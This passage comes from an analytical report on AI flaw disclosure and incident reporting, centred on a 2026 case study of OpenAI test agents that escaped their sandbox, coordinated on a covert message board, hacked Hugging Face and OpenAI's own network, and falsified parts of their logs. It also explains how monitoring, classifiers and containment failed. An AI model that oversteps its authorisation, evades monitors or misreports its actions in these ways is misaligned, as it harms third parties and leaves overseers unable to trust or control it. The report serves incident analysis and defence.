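Developers can invite outsiders to test earlier. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic paid researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed. The same platforms, contracts and vetted testers could be used for an internal model. But Anthropic chose what to test and when, and it was preparing those classifiers for sale. Its promise to give the government early access is also tied to a broad release. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research might therefore never begin such testing.

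CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that safe tests can't fully reproduce military networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that testers shouldn't try to, given recent containment failures. A model could behave well in a simplified test but badly on the developer's own machines, so outside testers of internal models would need access to records of how the company uses them.

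Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment, unreleased models and the monitoring of internal use, including during training and tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and products, and its approach to disclosing incidents. These documents cover the right systems, but each company writes its own, and readers have no independent way to learn what it left out.

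#### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering a misaligned internal model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reporting duty applies whether or not the model is on sale. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns.

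New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Neither deadline is short enough to help anyone stop a fast-moving incident. The reports would be more useful for learning, but the threshold excludes much of what a developer would want others to learn from. OpenAI's long-running model changed its approach to avoid a scanner, but its output openly explained this and nobody was injured. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this case falls outside the California definition.

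The reporting duty also begins only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor internal monitoring could look safer to the state than a careful one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring minimum monitoring standards as well as reports.

The state systems have little connection with the researchers' systems. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a coordination tool, and it doesn't prepare reports in the form regulators require. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw may therefore tell every affected developer but not the authority that could compel those developers to act.

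#### When several developers share a weakness

Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's model, and the severity scale may handle these cases badly. Suppose the same prompt makes two rival models write equally dangerous attacks. Each developer could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, since attackers can get the same help from the other. Both would then rate the flaw's severity as zero, although fixing both models would take the capability away from attackers.

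A coordinator can avoid this by rating the flaw once for all the affected models. The bug bounty company 0DIN does something similar in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, based partly on how many models and vendors they affect, so a shared weakness counts as more serious.

Misaligned behaviour could have shared causes too. Hiscott and colleagues reported that by August 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. If a shared training method made such behaviour more likely, each developer would benefit from knowing what the other had found. CERT/CC could pass on a warning about a faulty sandbox much as it does for other software. A flawed training method would be harder for it to handle, because the details may be among a company's most valuable secrets and there may be no patch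 to distribute.

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which might be a better channel for such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether companies are actively sharing information under it.

### Lasting capacity or a narrow channel?

The case for lasting capacity rests on how much changed in a short time. Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic had published a draft scale, opened a channel for anyone to report a cyber jailbreak, and promised the government early access to its models. Some of these changes would be awkward to reverse. Researchers who have reported a flaw without signing a confidentiality agreement are unlikely to want to sign one next time, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave can now ask other developers why they don't offer the same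 terms. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal in November suggests that demand for a common scale continued after Fable 5 returned.

However, the new channel covers only one kind of harm in one model. Anthropic kept its stricter terms for weapons-related jailbreaks, and no other leading developer had matched the open programme by August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another explanation is that security researchers already had habits, platforms and legal norms for reporting hacking flaws, so a cyber programme was the easiest kind to open. Both explanations imply that somebody will have to deliberately build a channel for misaligned behaviour, where there is less experience to copy.

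The crisis did little to create the institutions that best fit the later problem. FLARE-AI grew out of a workshop in 2024, and its creators had finished consulting experts by August 2025. California's law was in force five months before Anthropic released Fable 5. CERT/CC is nearly four decades old. Their designers had time to think about flaws that involve no attacker, models that have no customers, and weaknesses that many organizations are responsible for, whereas Anthropic and the government had to settle an argument about one jailbreak. But FLARE-AI depends on developers agreeing to receive its reports, and a crisis can lead a company to agree within weeks to something researchers have requested for years.

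A crisis can also make people less willing to report. Amazon's findings led to the worldwide withdrawal of another company's product before the two sides had agreed on what the findings meant. The next tester with an ambiguous result may hesitate to share it, and the next developer may dispute it harder or insist on stricter confidentiality. Moussouris and others also feared that companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders need. Published criteria would make testers less reluctant to report jailbreaks, because they could predict roughly how officials would react. For misaligned behaviour in an internal model, the person with the ambiguous result will usually work for the company whose product is at stake.

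## A test case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test inside the company reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No customer had asked the agents to do this, and nobody had jailbroken them. The first person to notice an internal model misbehaving usually works for the company that built it, and several OpenAI employees were in that position. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, whereas the company had years of practice at protecting its products from outsiders.

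### How the agents got out

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these were probably impossible.

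Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another inside Artifactory. They exchanged ideas for cheating, exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly available online. Using those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied private data, including four code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a deployed model, with reduced safeguards.

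### Two months of warnings

The first warning came in late May, when OpenAI was still training new research models. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a more serious alert in July did not know that the board existed or how important it was.

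On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped, perhaps because a hacking alarm seemed normal during a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

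They then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and software that let the agents run commands. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

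The repair lasted only hours after the tests resumed. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The earliest runs it examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the public internet by another route at six minutes past midnight. Agents had set up a new message board by the end of 8 July.

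The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from early on 11 July until 13 July. At one stage, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

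At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory. By then, agents were taking over more of the company's own research network, some using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

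OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and its staff had correctly identified the message board. Better detection would have helped later, but in June the company needed to decide differently about what it had already detected.

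### What carried over

Ordinary security monitoring raised all three of OpenAI's alerts. The tools responded to a network scan, a failing service and odd use of credentials, and would have responded the same way to a human intruder. The alerts didn't depend on detecting misalignment or working out the agents' goals. This is good evidence that conventional security can help control a misbehaving model.

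However, the agents made themselves easier to detect. One alert came only after they had overloaded a service, and a quieter group might not have triggered it. Also, no alarm at OpenAI led the company to the agents while they were attacking Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had the clearest success. It uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and this system flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. These tools worked against an autonomous attacker before anyone knew whose it was.

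Hugging Face's response may not have ended most of the attack. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but it could not determine why. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents were also fairly restrained. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A model trying to destroy data might have done so before anyone could respond.

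Coordinated disclosure also worked, with little change to a process designed for flaws found by human researchers. JFrog and OpenAI fixed the flaws that the misbehaving agents had discovered, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that credit OpenAI with eight of them.

But no outside institution connected the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, yet the companies discovered the link only when they compared credentials on 20 July. A shared centre for incident reports could have looked for such matches, but it would have needed technical details from both companies, and OpenAI did not know until that day that it had a related incident to report.

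### What did not carry over

#### Safeguards in the wrong place

OpenAI had strong safeguards for its products but did not use them in this test. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks hacking, because the test would otherwise underestimate what the models can do.

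The same reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff. With one, OpenAI could have measured the agents' hacking ability while also checking whether they were attacking anything outside the task. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, so the failure was that it didn't extend this monitoring to the agents in these tests.

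Removing safeguards also made the sandbox more important. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI was trying to measure the agents' ability to find such flaws, so the test relied on a barrier that a successful model might be able to break.

#### A procedure meant for intruders

The response on 5 July would have been sensible after an ordinary break-in. Staff preserved the evidence, revoked credentials, repaired the flaw and told the vendor. An outside attacker would then have needed a new way in. But OpenAI itself restarted the attackers two days later and gave them the same kind of task.

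The model had also changed since the first escapes, in a way that repairing Artifactory did not address. OpenAI had trained it while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

Security staff could not be expected to infer all this from an unauthorised account. They would have needed to hear from the team that saw the message board in May and from people who understood how the model was trained. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require several specialist teams.

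#### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by their developers. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

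METR's investigators had a similar problem at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, and its cyber classifiers at first interfered. OpenAI then let them use the model without those classifiers, which METR described as crucial for the work.

These cases show a drawback of wide safety margins that is easy to miss in normal use. A programmer can usually put up with a refused request, but a company under attack may not have time to find another model. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that security teams shouldn't assume their response tools will work on real attack material.

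OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. The programme gives approved defenders fuller use of OpenAI's models. Vetted access does little to restrain a misaligned model directly, but it can help with control if developers approve likely responders before an incident.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

After the incident, OpenAI tested how several of its safeguards would have performed.

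| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Product instructions and the software around the model | Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Cyber classifiers | Would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions, as deployed in August | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face |

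The hundredfold reduction is the most striking result, but it applies to each agent's tendency to attack and not to the chance of an incident. METR reported that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000 and that 5% of them would attack infrastructure without the safeguards, or about 1,000 agents. A hundredfold reduction would leave about 10. If the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one attacked would still be

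1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.9%. One agent can start a message board and recruit others. Ten attackers would probably have achieved much less than hundreds, though, because the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries.

OpenAI called these experiments preliminary and did not say which model produced the result. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal model that was mainly responsible. A deployed model's good behaviour under product instructions would be weaker evidence about a model trained to be more persistent.

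Automatic review also depends on what happens after it flags an action. In OpenAI's coding product, the reviewer examines actions that need extra permission, then blocks them or asks the user. These tests had no user to ask, so OpenAI would have had to block the action or send the question to its staff. The agents also built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer that examined only actions needing extra permission might have missed this.

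The classifier result is harder to interpret. METR thought cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not assess this. But ExploitGym tasks require attacks, so a classifier that detects attacks will also flag legitimate work, and might have blocked much of the test. To distinguish the intrusion from legitimate work, a monitor would have to compare each target with the one the agent had permission to attack.

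The monitoring result is the most relevant to control because OpenAI could have used this safeguard without spoiling the test. An alert more than a day before the breach would have left staff time to stop the runs. But an actual alert two weeks before the breach had not led staff to stop the run, and the later alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it.

#### Why hindsight flatters a safeguard

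OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, then estimated how well its current system would have caught it. The result shows that the system can detect conduct its designers have already examined, but the next group of agents may do something the designers haven't thought of. Judging a jailbreak fix by whether last month's attacks still work has the same problem.

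Replaying an attack also doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have faced, and OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with its result. If a monitor had wrongly flagged only 1 in 500 of 20,000 agents, staff would have received 40 false alerts. After a few dozen, they might have treated a real alert much as they treated the one of 27 June.

A working safeguard would also have changed what the agents did next. When OpenAI's repairs closed one route to the internet, agents found another. A safeguard that blocks most of the dangerous actions in an old record might therefore not have prevented most of the harm, because a persistent agent can respond to each block. The agents might equally have given up, and replaying the record can't show which they would have done.

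OpenAI also had an interest in the test results. They suggest that its products were safer than the research environment where the incident happened, which is reassuring to customers. The results could still be correct, and OpenAI published plenty of evidence against itself in the same report, but no outsider has confirmed the results.

An advance trial would freeze the monitor and its alarm threshold before anyone knew what the monitor had to detect. Independent testers would then invent new kinds of misbehaviour, hide them among ordinary runs, and measure how many the monitor caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long staff took to stop the run. METR found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

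### What METR found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company in July and August and studied the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

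OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about it, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI system classified the agents, and METR had no time to check the results in detail.

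The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained a flag, so submitting the flags they had calculated would have earned full marks, and the attack could not have improved their scores. By late August, OpenAI had reached a similar view of this part of the agents' reasoning. Hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the motive METR identified.

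#### Agents that altered their own records

About 7% of the agents had altered parts of their records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR saw only small, obvious experiments with this technique, and the steps needed to set it up remained visible. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

OpenAI, by contrast, stated that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant only that agents had not erased or rewritten earlier entries. METR also found no case in which an agent succeeded in doing so. Either way, a developer can't assume that a record of an agent's actions is accurate once the agent controls the machine that carries them out. Independent records from the network or other machines would provide a check.

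The agents' written reasoning was much more candid. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They tried to deceive the automatic scorer but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This supports OpenAI's claim that monitoring the reasoning would have worked in July. It is weaker evidence for relying on that monitoring with later models such as Astra, which has more control over what it writes.

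A few agents refused to take part after reading the board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Most hesitations had little effect. One agent paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

#### The limits of the investigation

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless, but Sol's analysis did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Developers face the same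 problem when they use a model to monitor closely related models.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair, and they could not run experiments on the internal model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said that this had affected some of its drafting decisions but not its main conclusions.

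METR's work therefore independently supports much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it doesn't support the retrospective tests. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and examine whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address them.

Even so, the access was unusual. During a crisis, OpenAI voluntarily shared more than a thousand unedited records and twice invited the team back when the team asked for better data. An outside group with less experience of AI agents would probably have learned much less in six days.

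### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most immediate changes were to containment. It removed Artifactory from the research environment involved and began requiring stronger sandboxes for risky work, with separate controls on network access inside and outside the sandbox. An agent that breaks one barrier should still face another. This is close to the approach FAR.AI recommended in 2023, which assumes that some part of the system will fail and limits the damage.

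The company also extended its monitoring. A monitor must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in a test. For Astra-class models, this applies to all other tool use too. Tests can still run without the classifiers that block hacking, but they must now have a monitor that watches for misalignment.

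The new response rule may matter more. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the default from June, when a run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and an ordinary network scan during a hacking test might not be rated that highly.

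OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond to misalignment, who can stop a run, and who can approve a restart. A clear rule about restarts might have helped most in July, when the tests resumed before the company understood what the agents had been doing. Several of these measures were still plans in August, including a system to stop tests automatically when staff don't respond.

Speed remains a problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. That would have been fast enough to prevent the theft of the 956 secrets on 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert. But it would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and had posted credentials from them on the message board by 05:04.

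Hugging Face now alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and OpenAI's most severe alerts now reach staff around the clock. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, but neither company has blamed weekend staffing for its difficulties.

Some of the changes are to training. OpenAI is rewarding its models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training addresses the agents' behaviour more directly than another repair to Artifactory would. It will help less if the models learn to avoid only the misconduct that OpenAI's graders can recognise.

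OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environment. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Some research was resuming by 26 August, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
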